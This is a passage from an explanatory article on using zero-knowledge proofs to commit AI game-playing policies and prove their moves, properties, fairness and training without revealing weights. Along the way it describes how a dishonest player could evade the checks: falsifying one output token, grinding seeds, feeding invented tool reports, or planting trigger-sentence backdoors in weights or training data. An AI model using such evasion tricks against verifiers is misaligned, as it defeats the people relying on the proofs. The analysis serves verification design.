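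Song chose the default with providers in mind that save money by running a smaller model or rounding the weights more coarsely, which affects most of the computation. Row has a different motive, and can run the whole network honestly and then change one token, the move. If the policy writes 200 tokens of private reasoning before the move, the false token is one of 201, and 105 samples miss it 59% of the time. Row can also get a new selection of samples by changing one random value near the top of its hash tree, and can repeat this until the selection misses the false token before beginning the proof. Song says the system isn't meant to prevent small changes to the output.

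If the reply contains only the move and at most an end marker, a false move makes up at least half of the third pool and the guarantee applies. In any case, a version for games should always check the move itself. That check would still leave a gap, because Row could falsify the output of a layer near the end of the network, so that the wrong move follows correctly from wrong scores. In a large network, this affects only a small part of the computation.

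The system is also still slow. Proving a reply from Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter network, took 450 seconds of GPU time with 153 samples, and Song hasn't yet completed the argument that this version of the proof hides the weights. For a player that can tolerate some loss of accuracy, the integer model is currently the better choice because it ties every move to the committed policy, and a player can gain as much from one false move in a game as from many.

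### Moves chosen at random

A policy may give only the probability of each move. In the softmax example, defection had a weight of 1 and cooperation a weight of 10, so Row should defect one time in eleven. Without a proof of the draw, Column could only count defections over many rounds and could never tell whether a particular defection was due to chance.

A proof that some random seed leads to the move is worthless if Row chose the seed. Row could try seeds until the draw was defection, which would take eleven attempts on average. It wouldn't have to rerun the network, since only the draw changes.

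Letting Column choose the seed creates the opposite problem. Sable derives its seed from a number the client sends, which suits a client who wants to be sure the server didn't pick the answer. But if Column knew Row's policy, it could try many numbers, send one that makes Row cooperate, and then defect.

Both players therefore have to contribute. The hidden draw in the seller's example did this with new commitments for every sale. A player that makes thousands of moves can commit once to a secret key K, together with its policy, and compute its share of each draw from K:

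1. In each round, Column sends a fresh random number t.
2. Row computes s from K and the round number with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.
3. The draw is u = s + t, reduced to a fixed range.
4. Row plays the move that u selects and proves that it followed these steps, without revealing K, s or u.

Suppose the range is 0 to 99, s is 81 and t is 82. Then u is 163 − 100 = 63. The weights add up to 11, so Row rescales u to 63 × 11/100 = 6.93. Defection occupies the interval from 0 to 1 and cooperation the interval from 1 to 11, so Row cooperates. Because the range is so small, rounding matters: ten of the 100 values of u lead to defection, giving it a probability of 10% instead of 9.1%. Song's sampling rule uses a 48-bit number at the corresponding step, so this kind of error is negligible.

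Row committed to K before it saw t, so if Column chooses t at random, Row can't influence u. Column doesn't know s, so it can't predict or steer u. The round number ensures that Column gets a new draw even if it sends the same t twice. Messages that Row writes after seeing t must not affect the draw, or Row could reword them until it liked the result.

Song's design uses a committed key and a number from the client, but the server then adds its own random number. This stops a client from learning about the network's hidden scores by repeating a request with the same number. It also lets the server keep trying random numbers until it gets a draw it wants, which Song again doesn't try to prevent. In a game, Row would have to either commit to its random number before Column sent t or leave it out, which it could do because the round number already makes each draw different.

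Floating-point rounding gives Row some further influence, because the proof has to accept any draw that honest rounding could have produced. Song estimates this leeway at about 8 to 24% when the network computes its final scores with 16-bit numbers and about 0.25% with 32-bit numbers. Song therefore requires 32-bit numbers. The leeway grows as the policy becomes less random. An integer model has no such leeway, because its weights for each move are exact.

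FlashProve covers only deterministic output, as Infobae reports, so a player with a mixed strategy would also need to prove the random draw. This should add little to the proof, since the draw takes a few multiplications and comparisons once the network's scores are available inside it.

### Prompts, memory and tools

If the policy reads any input besides the stated history, Row can change its move by changing that input. A language model with committed weights will often defect if its prompt contains an instruction to do so, and Row could write a new prompt for every round. The weights alone are therefore hardly a policy, so C also has to cover the prompt and the rules for choosing a move from the network's scores.

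Song shows how to do this without revealing the prompt. The commitment includes all hidden prompts and templates, and each proof shows that the network read exactly these, in the right places. Song pads them to a fixed length so that the proof doesn't reveal their length. To change its prompt, Row would have to publish a new commitment, which Column can see and refuse.

Even when both players know the history, Row may have some choice over the network's input, because the same text can often be divided into tokens in several ways. Row could look for a division that leads to the move it wants, so the players must agree on one exact encoding. Song's encoding also keeps the players' words separate from the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Otherwise, Column could write a message that the network would read as one of Row's earlier messages.

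If the network can read only part of the history, the policy must specify which part. Otherwise, Row could leave out the round in which it made a promise.

Many policies also keep private notes from one round to the next. Column can't compare these with anything, so Row must commit to them as it goes. In a simplified version of Song's method, Row publishes a value after each round i,

S_i = H(S_{i−1}, i, x_i, a_i, m_i, r_i),

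where H is a hash function, x_i is what the policy received, a_i is its reply, m_i is its notes and r_i is a random salt. The next proof shows that the policy started from the notes hidden in S_i. The first notes have to be part of C. Row could still return to an earlier value and continue from there, for example to undo a note that Column had cheated or been promised something. Column prevents this by keeping the latest value and rejecting any proof that starts from another.

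Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a complete one. Suppose Row's policy outputs, "I will cooperate this round. I will defect in the next." Row could send only the first sentence with a valid proof. Sable's proof also covers the rule for when a reply ends, so Row could not pass off the shortened reply as complete.

Information from outside the game is harder to secure. Suppose Row's policy cooperates unless a reputation service reports that Column has cheated someone. Row could invent such a report, feed it to the policy, defect and still give a valid proof. Committing to the report would not help, since that only fixes what Row claims the service sent. Song's system doesn't check whether the results of outside tools are true. The players could agree on a service that signs its reports, and Row could then prove that the report is recent and validly signed. They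 would have to trust the service, but only for the facts it supplies. If the information comes from a program Row runs itself, such as a calculator or a second network, Row can commit to that program too and prove what it output.

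## What can an observer still learn about the hidden policy?

A zero-knowledge move proof reveals only that Row's policy gives the move a on the history h. Column learns another such fact about the policy with every move.

### What the moves reveal

Each of the 32 memory-one policies is a string of five bits, one for each situation that Row can meet. Row's first move in each situation reveals one bit and rules out half of the remaining policies. Repeated situations reveal nothing new, so 2^(5−k) policies remain after Row has met k different situations.

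If both players cooperate in every round, Column sees only Row's first move and its response to mutual cooperation. Eight policies fit these observations, including tit-for-tat and "always cooperate". Four of the eight respond to a defection by defecting, so Column can't tell whether Row would punish a defection, however long the game lasts.

Column can find out by defecting. Against tit-for-tat, five rounds are enough to identify the whole policy:

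| Round | Column's move | Row's move | Situation Row responds to (Row's last move first) | Policies left | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | Cooperate | Start of the game | 16 | 5 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | CD | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | DD | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | DC | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | Cooperate | Cooperate | CC | 1 | 3 |

Column learns the whole secret but gets 12 points, 3 fewer than if it had cooperated throughout. Against "always cooperate", the same five moves reveal only three bits, because Row never defects and so two of the situations never arise. The four remaining policies behave identically in this game, so Column doesn't need the missing bits.

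The proofs make these observations more useful by letting Column rule out a policy for good. Without them, Row could have switched policies in the third round, which would make Column's list of candidates worthless. Column can also pass the moves and proofs on to Row's next opponent. Row could prevent opponents from pooling their records by making a new commitment for each game, but it would then start each game without the reputation it had earned under earlier commitments.

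Column can't see how a large network responds to every possible history because there are too many, and each choice between two moves reveals at most one bit. Messages can reveal much more. Qwen2.5-32B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 152,064, so a single token can carry up to 17 bits. Column can also train its own network to imitate the moves and messages it has seen, without needing Row's weights. The imitation only has to be good enough to predict Row in the situations that matter.

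An observer learns less from each move when the policy is randomized. If Row forgives a defection one time in three, Column needs about 100 observations to estimate that rate with a standard error of five percentage points.

Secrecy therefore gives a player that fears being simulated more time before a rival can predict it. With a copy of Row's policy, Column could test it on invented histories before the game, but without one it has to run its tests in the game itself, where each test uses up a round and may provoke retaliation. Column can still predict Row better as Row meets more varied situations, even if every proof is perfect. Row keeps its policy secret longest by playing with steady cooperators. If many of its opponents test it, Row should plan to replace the policy from time to time.

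### The architecture

From the start, Column usually knows a network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. The checking program needs this information to determine which equations the proof should satisfy. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, as Infobae reports. Sable's public description also includes the scales of the weights and all the lookup tables.

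A few of these numbers can identify the model that Row started from. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B both have 64 layers with 5,120 inputs, but the first has 40 query heads per layer and the second has 64. If Row adapted one of these models for the game, Column can download the original and use it as a rough substitute for the secret policy.

The architecture also limits the number of policies that Column has to consider. Five observations identify tit-for-tat only because Column knows that the policy looks back one round. A policy that looks back two rounds has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 bits. Uninterrupted cooperation reveals three of those bits and leaves 2^18 (about 262,000) possible policies, compared with eight when the policy looks back one round.

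Two recent lines of work hide the architecture as well. Both build on rank-one constraint systems (R1CS), a common way to write a computation as equations. Each equation sets the product of two sums equal to a third sum, and three tables of coefficients record which values appear in which sum. For a neural network, the tables show which numbers the network multiplies and where the results go, so they effectively describe its architecture. To hide the architecture, Row has to commit to the tables too.

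*Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how to hide the architecture of convolutional networks, which process images or other grids by sliding small filters across them. Earlier proofs for such networks revealed the order of the layers, any shortcuts between them, the size of the filters and how far they move at each step. The paper generalises R1CS so that the prover can commit to the architecture more efficiently, and adds a proof that the committed architecture is valid. A valid architecture must define a function, with exactly one output for each input. Without this proof, Row could commit to a set of equations that both cooperation and defection satisfy, and later prove whichever move it liked.

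In a test on VGG-16 that proved 64 runs at a time, the method took 30% longer than the fastest earlier system for convolutional networks, which reveals the architecture. It was 2.3 times faster than zkCNN, a system from 2021. Hiding the architecture is therefore practical for a policy of that size, at least if the player can wait and prove 64 moves together.

R1CS becomes unwieldy for larger networks because its tables grow with the number of weights. In *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*, Cong, Chow and colleagues (2026) instead write equations between whole matrices. A network of 60 matrices, each 4,000 by 4,000, has 960 million weights, but the tables describing its architecture only need to grow with the number of matrices.

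For M matrices of size n × n, proving time and memory grow in proportion to n²M, the number of weights. The proof's size and checking time grow only with the logarithm of nM. Cong and colleagues infer from these growth rates that their protocol, zkSMART, can handle networks of up to a billion parameters, a four-hundredth of the size of Llama 4 Maverick. They also say that zkSMART proves deep networks faster than Evalyn, a 2025 system that hides the architecture by proving that a valid proof exists.

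Hiding the architecture may weaken soundness, because Row can then choose the architecture as well as the weights, which gives it more freedom to design a computation for an attack on the Fiat–Shamir transform. Hiding the architecture also rules out Solberg's safeguard of taking the network's description from a public register.

Row can also hide a policy's structure without new cryptography, by putting a small policy inside a large standard network and setting the unused weights to zero. Song cites a 2026 attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a dishonest provider uses such weights to avoid most of the computation that its customers are paying for. In a game, nobody has paid Row for a large network, so using the same trick is legitimate. Column sees the standard architecture and learns only an upper limit on the policy's complexity. However, Row has to prove the large network's computation for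 every move.

### How often Row can use one commitment

A hash-based commitment can stop hiding the policy if it is used for many proofs. Each time the prover shows that its weights match the commitment, it reveals some of the committed polynomial's values, and enough values determine the polynomial.

Suppose Row hides a weight of 5 in the polynomial 5 + 7s, where 7 is a random number. If Column sees that the value at s = 2 is 19, it learns nothing about the weight, because for every possible weight some random number gives 19. But if a later proof reveals that the value at s = 3 is 26, only one line fits both values, and Column can calculate the weight. More random coefficients allow more proofs, but any fixed number of coefficients allows only a limited number. A new mask for each proof doesn't help, as Song points out, because Column still has to see values of the original polynomial.

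Sable adds no random coefficients at all. It turns each column of 2^23 weights into 2^24 values, arranged in 2^22 groups of four, and every proof reveals 153 groups chosen at random. After T proofs, the fraction of values that Column has seen is on average

1 − e^(−153T/2^22).

Any half of the values is enough to determine all the weights. Column has half of them after about 19,000 moves (T = 2^22 × ln 2/153), or 190 games of 100 moves. Column can test a guess about the policy even sooner, because Sable's commitment contains no salt.

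FlashProve's commitment hides the weights for up to 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests. A GPU that takes 223 seconds per full batch would reach that limit after 4.9 years of continuous work, or after 1.3 years if it proved single moves at 58.8 seconds each. Row would then have to make a new commitment and prove that the new one contains the same policy, or lose its reputation.

Song's system removes the limit by keeping the sampled values secret. A hash still selects random positions, 123 in this case, but the values there are secret inputs to the proof. Row proves that they match the commitment without showing them to Column, so one commitment can serve any number of proofs. However, the system needs a one-time proof that the commitment is well formed, which took an hour on a consumer GPU for a network with 0.6 billion parameters. It also stores up to 64 bytes per parameter,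 which would come to about 26 terabytes for a network as large as Maverick.

Row can also reuse the powers of g₀ and g₁ that hide tit-for-tat. Each Schnorr proof masks the exponent ρ with a new random number k, so Row can prove the same bit as often as it likes, but it must never use the same k twice. In the earlier example, k was 7, ρ was 5, and Row answered the challenge 4 with 5. If Row used k = 7 again and the challenge was 6, it would answer 7 + 6 × 5 = 37, which is 4 modulo 11. The challenges differ by 2 and the answers by −1, which is 10 modulo 11, so Column could calculate that 2ρ = 10 and ρ = 5.

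A mistake like this in Row's software would reveal the secret, but Column's checks would never detect it because every proof would still be valid. Unlike soundness, which depends on the verifier's program, secrecy depends on the prover's. Help Net Security reports that nobody has formally verified FlashProve's prover, so people have to audit it by reading the code. According to Song, the formal proof that FlashProve is zero-knowledge covers only single requests, not the batches that make it fast.

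Batches can also expose the histories of other games. In Sable, whoever checks a batch needs all the texts in it. Solberg therefore recommends that a batch contain only one client's texts, unless the verifier is an auditor who may see them all. A player that used Sable to prove moves from 24 games in one batch would show each opponent the histories of the other 23 games.

### Time, size and missing proofs

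Column can also observe whether a proof arrives, when it arrives and how large it is, because the zero-knowledge guarantee covers only the proof's contents.

According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes to make a proof could leak information about the weights, and the prototype has no protection against this. For example, a prover for a mixture of experts might load only the sub-networks that a history calls for. It would then take longer when the history called for many different ones, and Column could learn from the delay how the network had divided up the work. If proofs grow with the length of the text, as Sable's do, their size can also reveal how long a policy reasoned in private before it moved.

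Row can fix both problems by making every proof look like the worst case. It can pad its private text to a fixed length, so that every proof has the same size, and send each proof at a time agreed in advance. Song requires that the size, arrival time and place in the queue never depend on secrets. Meeting this requirement is easier in a game than in a commercial service, because players can agree to exchange all proofs after the last round.

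Missing proofs are harder to disguise. If Row plays a floating-point network's moves and proves them with an integer model, the failures usually occur where the best moves have nearly equal scores. Each failure therefore shows Column a history where a small change might turn defection into cooperation, which is useful to anyone trying to manipulate the policy.

Even rare proof failures can reveal which policy Row uses. Suppose Column suspects that Row uses one of two policies. The first has no valid proof for one history in a thousand, while the second never fails. If Row uses the first policy and Column tries 3,000 random histories, Column has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Song argues that any failure rate above zero eventually allows such a test. If Column has copies of both policies, it can be much quicker by searching for a history on which only one fails and then steering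 the game there.

Song's design tolerates honest rounding errors. It aims for at most one failure in about a million responses, even when the other party writes prompts intended to cause failures. Deliberate refusals must follow published rules that don't depend on anything secret, and a public log records outages.

A player with an integer model can build the default move for failing inputs into the policy itself. Row then uses the same form of proof whether or not an input fails, so Column sees only an ordinary move. A separate proof of failure would tell Column that one had occurred.

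## What can be proved about the whole policy before it plays?

A move proof shows only that Row fixed its rule beforehand, so Row would pass every check on its moves even if it had committed to "always defect" or to cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last.

A property proof can rule out such policies before the first move. Row proves that it knows a policy W and a salt r such that C = Com(W; r) and W satisfies a public condition. The proof becomes harder as the condition covers more histories. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski's seller only had to compare two secret prices to prove incentive compatibility, but neural networks seldom allow such a shortcut.

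### Four entries out of five

A memory-one policy has five entries, and Row can prove some of them while hiding the rest. In the earlier example, Row committed to tit-for-tat by publishing 12, 18, 9, 9 and 13. If Row reveals the first four exponents, Column can recompute the first four numbers. Column then knows how Row opens the game and how it responds to every outcome except mutual defection. That response is still hidden in the fifth number, 13.

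Column doesn't need to know the fifth entry, because whatever its value, Column's best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. That earns Column 2 points more than cooperating throughout. If Row had instead hidden the third entry, its response when Column alone defects, Column would not know whether Row retaliates. Against a Row that doesn't retaliate, Column gets 5 points a round by always defecting.

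Some properties depend on fewer entries. A memory-one policy never defects first exactly when its first two entries are 1. Row can prove this by revealing two exponents, which leaves eight possible policies.

A network has no separate entries to reveal, so Row would have to prove its move on every history. A policy that looks back ten rounds has about 1.4 million histories, and at FlashProve's 9.3 seconds per move, proving them all would take one GPU five months. If the players also exchange messages, there are far too many possible histories for any computer. Row can then either prove how its policy behaves on a sample of histories or derive a guarantee from the weights without running the network on each history.

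### Scores on a test

Peng and colleagues use the term "verifiable testing" for proofs that a reported score comes from a committed model and a declared test set. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents an early general system for this. The software turns a network into equations, proves the network's run on each test item and attaches a hash of the weights to every proof. A user who later doubts one of the model's answers can demand a proof of that answer and compare its hash with the one from the test.

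Publishing all these proofs reveals the model's output on every test item, and a rival could use those outputs to train an imitation. South and colleagues therefore describe a further proof that combines the results and reveals only the score.

Their system took 3.1 seconds per item for an image classifier with 19,800 weights. For a language model with 250,000 weights, it needed a 219 GB file of proving data and took 46 minutes per run, so testing the model on 100 histories would have taken more than three days. FlashProve could test a model with over a million times as many weights on 100 histories in about 15.5 minutes, though on much faster hardware.

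A public test set has a weakness when the prover wants to cheat. If Row knows the histories in advance, it can train a policy that cooperates on exactly those and defects everywhere else. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prevent this by changing the order of events:

1. The auditor announces how it will calculate the score and which scores it will accept.
2. The model's owner commits to the weights.
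3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The owner proves the committed model's score on those texts.

Liang and colleagues report proving times for a 512-token text of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. They added up benchmarks of separate operations on artificial inputs to get these times, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer.

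Liang and colleagues also suggest scoring the difference between two groups of texts as a measure of fairness. Column could use such a score to measure how much more often Row cooperates after Column cooperates than after Column defects. Tit-for-tat would score 1, while "always cooperate" and "always defect" would both score 0.

Row should prove only the total across the tested histories. If Column chose the histories and saw Row's move on each one, it could search for a history that makes Row cooperate with a defector. Row should also limit the number of tests, because a total for a single history reveals Row's move on it.

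### Every input in a region

Testing a policy can't establish with certainty what it will do on histories outside the test. A robustness proof shows that a network makes the same decision for every input within some distance of a chosen one, including inputs nobody has tried.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves a network's robustness without revealing its weights. Its system, PANDA, builds on CROWN, an established method that bounds each neuron's curved or bent response with straight lines above and below it.

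Suppose Row's policy has one input x, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and one neuron that outputs max(0, z), where z = 1 + 2x. Cooperation's score exceeds defection's by

2 − max(0, z)/2.

Row wants to prove that this lead is positive for every permitted x. Since z lies between −1 and 3, the neuron's output is 0 at one end of the range and 3 at the other. The straight line through these two points is 0.75z + 0.75, and the output never rises above it between them. The lead is therefore at least

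2 − (0.75z + 0.75)/2 = 1.25 − 0.75x,

which is never less than 0.5. Row cooperates throughout the region, and it has shown this without testing individual values of x.

In a larger network, CROWN finds such lines for every neuron, layer by layer. Row runs CROWN outside the proof, commits to the lines, and proves that they are valid. For the neuron above, Row only has to show that the upper line has the right value at both ends of the range, and that a lower line satisfies a similarly simple condition.

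Some networks use S-shaped functions such as tanh instead, and a line could cross one of these curves between the ends of a neuron's range. The gap between line and curve can be smallest only at an end or where both have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points, so four checks are enough. Revealing which of these points lie inside the range would reveal information about the weights. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by using the same set of conditions in every case.

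PANDA took 226 seconds on one processor core to prove robustness around one image for a classifier with 2.9 million weights. Checking the proof took about 10 seconds, and the proof was 17 MB. With tanh activations, proving took 334 seconds. A proof for a much smaller network, which selects safe actions for lunar robots, took 37 seconds. *FairProof* (2024), an earlier system that proves a fairness value for each input, handled only about a hundred weights because its proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

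Zhong and colleagues timed PANDA without the masks that hide the weights, and they estimate that the masks would multiply proving time by only a small factor. CROWN can fail to confirm that a robust network is robust, because the lines leave some slack. Rounding can also shift the bounds slightly. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had confirmed, but they have not proved that rounding can never make PANDA accept a false claim. They say a system called Azkaban does guarantee this, but with slower proving and much larger proofs.

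For a player, such regions are most useful when the history contains quantities, such as prices or delivery times. Row could prove that it accepts every price between 40 and 60, with the rest of the history fixed. Regions are less useful for past moves. If the network's input is 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, the region within 0.1 of a history contains no other history, and the region within 1 contains every history.

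With a separate range for each input, Row could fix the inputs for the last round at mutual cooperation and let those for earlier rounds vary from 0 to 1. A successful proof would show that Row cooperates after mutual cooperation, whatever happened before. CROWN's calculation allows separate ranges, but wider ranges make its linear bounds less accurate, so the proof might fail even for a policy that has the property. PANDA also doesn't cover language models, only simple feed-forward networks, in which each layer passes its output straight to the next.

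Column may not want to reveal to Row which histories it is asking about. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Nianyun Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, in which the model's owner and the input's owner compute the bounds together without showing each other their data. This takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the model and the network connection. However, the security guarantee assumes that both follow the protocol, which is a poor assumption about a player who gains by cheating.

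#### Fairness across a population

Fairness proofs can cover a whole population of inputs. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof about the difference between two groups in how often a model makes a favourable decision. The proof uses only the model's weights and some summary statistics about the groups. In a game, the two groups might be agents from the player's own developer and agents from everyone else, and the player might promise to cooperate equally often with both.

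For a model with a single layer and one output, the difference is at most

|w·δ|/4 + |w|·Δ/2,

where w is the list of weights, δ contains the difference between the groups' averages for each input, and Δ contains the largest distance of any member from its own group's average. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and |w| is the list of weights without their signs.

Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, the averages differ by 0.1 and 0.3, and no member is more than 0.5 from its group's average on either input. The first part of the bound is 0.1/4 = 0.025 and the second is 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the bound is 0.775. Almost all of it comes from allowing for the worst possible spread within each group. In a deeper network, this allowance accumulates from layer to layer.

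FairZK is fast enough, proving such a bound for a network with 47 million weights in 343 seconds on a laptop, but its bounds are loose. In a smaller test on income data, the groups' rates differed by 0.007 and the bound was 54.79, although two rates can never differ by more than 1. Every bound Zhang and colleagues report in their fairness tests is above 1. They treat the number as a relative score for comparing models with the same architecture, and in their experiments it fell as fairness improved. In a game, a bound above 1 gives Column no protection, because it permits any behaviour.

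OATH, an earlier method, proves the model's decisions on 7,600 inputs and measures the difference directly. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take 115 days for a model with 42.5 million weights. The result would be much more informative than their bound, but it would again cover only a sample of inputs.

### How alike are two hidden policies?

Two players may want to know whether their policies are the same without revealing them. Comparing their published commitments doesn't help, because different salts give different values even for identical policies. Cryptographers call this the socialist millionaires' problem, after two people who want to learn only whether they are equally rich.

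One solution represents Row's policy by a number x and Column's by a number y. Using encrypted values, the players jointly compute

k(x − y)

modulo a large prime, where k is a random number that neither of them knows. If the policies are equal, the result is 0. Otherwise, the result is a random number, which tells the players only that the policies differ. The chance that it happens to be 0 is negligible.

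Each player must also prove that its number came from its committed policy. Otherwise, Column could keep entering guesses until it found Row's policy. With this proof, Column gets a single guess and has to play the policy it guessed.

Exact equality is a very strict test for networks. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, gives a different list of weights but exactly the same moves. Two networks trained separately will almost never have equal weights, however similarly they behave. The players can instead compare behaviour on random histories:

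1. Both players register their commitments.
2. Each commits to a random number. They then open both numbers and use the sum to draw 100 histories.
3. Each player proves what its committed policy does on every history.
4. They count how often the moves agree.

If the policies disagree on 5% of the histories from which the players draw, the chance that all 100 checks agree is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. The following table gives the number of checks needed to reduce the chance of a perfect score to 1%, with the time each player would need to prove its moves with FlashProve in full batches.

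| Policies disagree on | Checks needed | GPU time per player |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of histories | 90 | 14 minutes |
| 1% of histories | 459 | 1.2 hours |
| 0.1% of histories | 4,603 | 12 hours |

In the simple version of this test, each player sees the other's 100 moves. To keep the moves secret, the players can commit to them, prove that the commitments are correct, and count the agreements with another joint computation. They then learn only the number of agreements, which could serve as the similarity score that Oesterheld and colleagues assume their players can observe.

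Both players need to contribute to the draw. If the histories came only from a hash of the commitments, Row could keep changing its salt and checking the new list before registering. If Row copied a policy that it expected Column to use and altered it on 5% of histories, it would need about 170 attempts on average to find a list that avoided all the alterations.

The distribution of histories matters as much as the number of checks. If the players generate histories by tossing a coin for each move, 50 rounds of mutual cooperation have a 1 in 4^50 chance of appearing, even though two cooperators would produce that history. But if all the histories come from games in which nobody defects, tit-for-tat and "always cooperate" make the same moves. The players could let their policies play each other and replace a few moves at random, so that the test includes both long cooperation and responses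 to defection.

Even with a good distribution, a perfect score limits only the average rate of disagreement, so testing cannot exclude rare hidden behaviour. Suppose Row's policy matches Column's except that it defects in the last round of a 1,000-round game. If each test history stops at a random round, 100 checks miss this difference 90% of the time. A policy could also change its behaviour only after a particular twenty-word sentence, which random histories would practically never contain.

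A region proof covers every input in its region, however rare, so it can rule out a defection there. The players might therefore combine a similarity test over many kinds of history with region proofs for the few situations where a defection would hurt most.

### Where the policy came from

A proof of training shows how the policy was produced. Peng and colleagues define verifiable training as showing that a model's weights result from running a declared procedure on committed data. In *zkDL* (2023), for example, the prover commits to the training data, the correct answers and the starting weights, then proves that the training computation was done correctly.

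A proof that the weights came from the declared training could rule out later edits, which tests miss. If Row trained a cooperative network and then edited the weights to make it defect after a certain sentence, the edited weights would no longer be the result of that training. But Row could put the same sentence into its secret training data and still give a valid proof. It could also train many networks from different random starts and commit only to the one it liked best. Making the data, procedure and starting weights public would remove these options, but Column could then repeat the training and obtain the policy.

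Proofs of training also take far longer than tests. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

zkLLMPoT proves that the committed weights, run through the declared architecture, achieve a certain score on texts that the auditor chose after the commitment. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", Liang and colleagues state that the proof leaves out the training steps, which is why the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the training took. Their comparison with Kaizen is therefore between a test of a finished model and a proof of how a model was made.

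The usual score is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. In published experiments that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who accepted only losses near 0.99 could confirm that a model had the skill this training gives. But the weights would also pass if the owner had copied them from someone else, trained them on different data or added a hidden trigger that the auditor's texts didn't contain.

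## Do these proofs give self-interested players a reason to cooperate?

Column has a reason to cooperate if it knows, before it moves, that Row will reward cooperation and that Row would lose by doing anything else. A property proof can show that Row's policy rewards cooperation. But Row can still ignore the policy it committed to, so something other than the cryptography has to give Row a reason to follow it.

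### Evidence before the move and after it

Suppose Column moves first in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Row replies after seeing Column's move. Row commits to a policy that answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and proves this before the game. If Row follows the policy, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Column should cooperate. But once Column has cooperated, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by following the policy. Row couldn't give a valid move proof for the defection, but Column would already have lost by then.

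A missing proof deters Row from defecting only if Row is penalized for it. Suppose Row leaves a deposit K with a third party, who returns it in exchange for a valid move proof. Row then gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − K by defecting, so any deposit above 2 makes defecting worse for Row than following the cooperative policy. The same deposit is enough when both players move at once, since Row gains 2 by departing from the policy if Column cooperates and only 1 if Column defects. The third party only runs the checking program and never sees the policy.

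A deposit does not discourage defection when the committed policy prescribes it. If Row commits to "always defect", it keeps the 5 points and gets its deposit back, however large the deposit is. Column therefore needs the property proof before it moves. The deposit then gives Column reason to expect that Row will play the policy described in the proof.

The deposit has to be larger if the checks are rare or late. If the third party checks one in ten moves at random, Row loses the deposit only one time in ten, so K must exceed 20. If Row proves its moves in batches of 24 and Column cooperates until a batch fails, Row can gain 2 in each of 24 rounds, so K must exceed 48.

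These amounts follow from the payoffs, not from the literature on hidden rules. When Canetti and colleagues extend their method to sequential games, they assume that a player whose statements turn out to be inconsistent may suffer severe consequences, but they don't model the consequences.

### Promises that need no proof

Two players in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma don't need cryptography if a third party can hold deposits and see their moves. They can sign a contract under which anyone who defects forfeits more than 2, which makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

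In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments of this type, where anyone watching the game can detect a violation. Courts or the loss of a reputation could enforce these commitments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that a promise probably has to be checkable in this way for any outsider to enforce it.

Such promises can help even when the players disagree about which deal to make. In one example, two countries dispute a seaway, and each can claim its part by announcement or by sending its navy. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, and if both do, each gets −10. Each country expects nearly 5, and no single agreement could satisfy both because the most they can share is 7.

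The countries can instead agree to play a substitute game. Each writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. They promise beforehand to turn each result into a particular lottery over real outcomes. A result originally worth v to a country is now worth 0.6v + 2, so 5 stays 5, 2 becomes 3.2 and 0 becomes 2. If both write "navy", the formula gives −4, which an even lottery between two announcements and two navies would achieve, although the paper's table lists −5.5. The other lotteries include a deal in which both countries claim the whole seaway, worth 8 to one and −1 to the other. Neither country would play its part in that deal without a binding promise.

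The substitute has the same structure as the original, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the countries would make the same choices in both. Neither country ends up worse off, whatever they would have done. The researchers call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

Proofs are useful when the moves alone don't show whether a player kept its promise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider players who credibly reveal what they would have done by default and promise to play some function of it. If all players can do this, a safe improvement exists whenever the default might lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. They call credible disclosure a strong assumption. A player with a committed policy could satisfy this assumption by proving what the policy does in the original game. But a player that expects such a deal might commit to an aggressive policy just to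 improve its starting point, and the proof can't show what the player would have done if it hadn't expected the deal.

### A repeated game with one hidden answer

When the game repeats, Row's policy can itself punish Column for defecting. Suppose Row commits to a memory-one policy and proves four of its five entries. The policy starts by cooperating, answers mutual cooperation with cooperation, and defects after CD and DD (Row's move is listed first). Row hides the policy's answer to DC, when Row defected and Column cooperated. Column then knows that Row punishes defection, but not whether Row forgives it.

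Let δ be the discount factor, so that a point in the next round is worth δ points now. It can also stand for the probability that there is a next round. Steady cooperation is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

to Column. What Column could get by defecting depends on the hidden answer.

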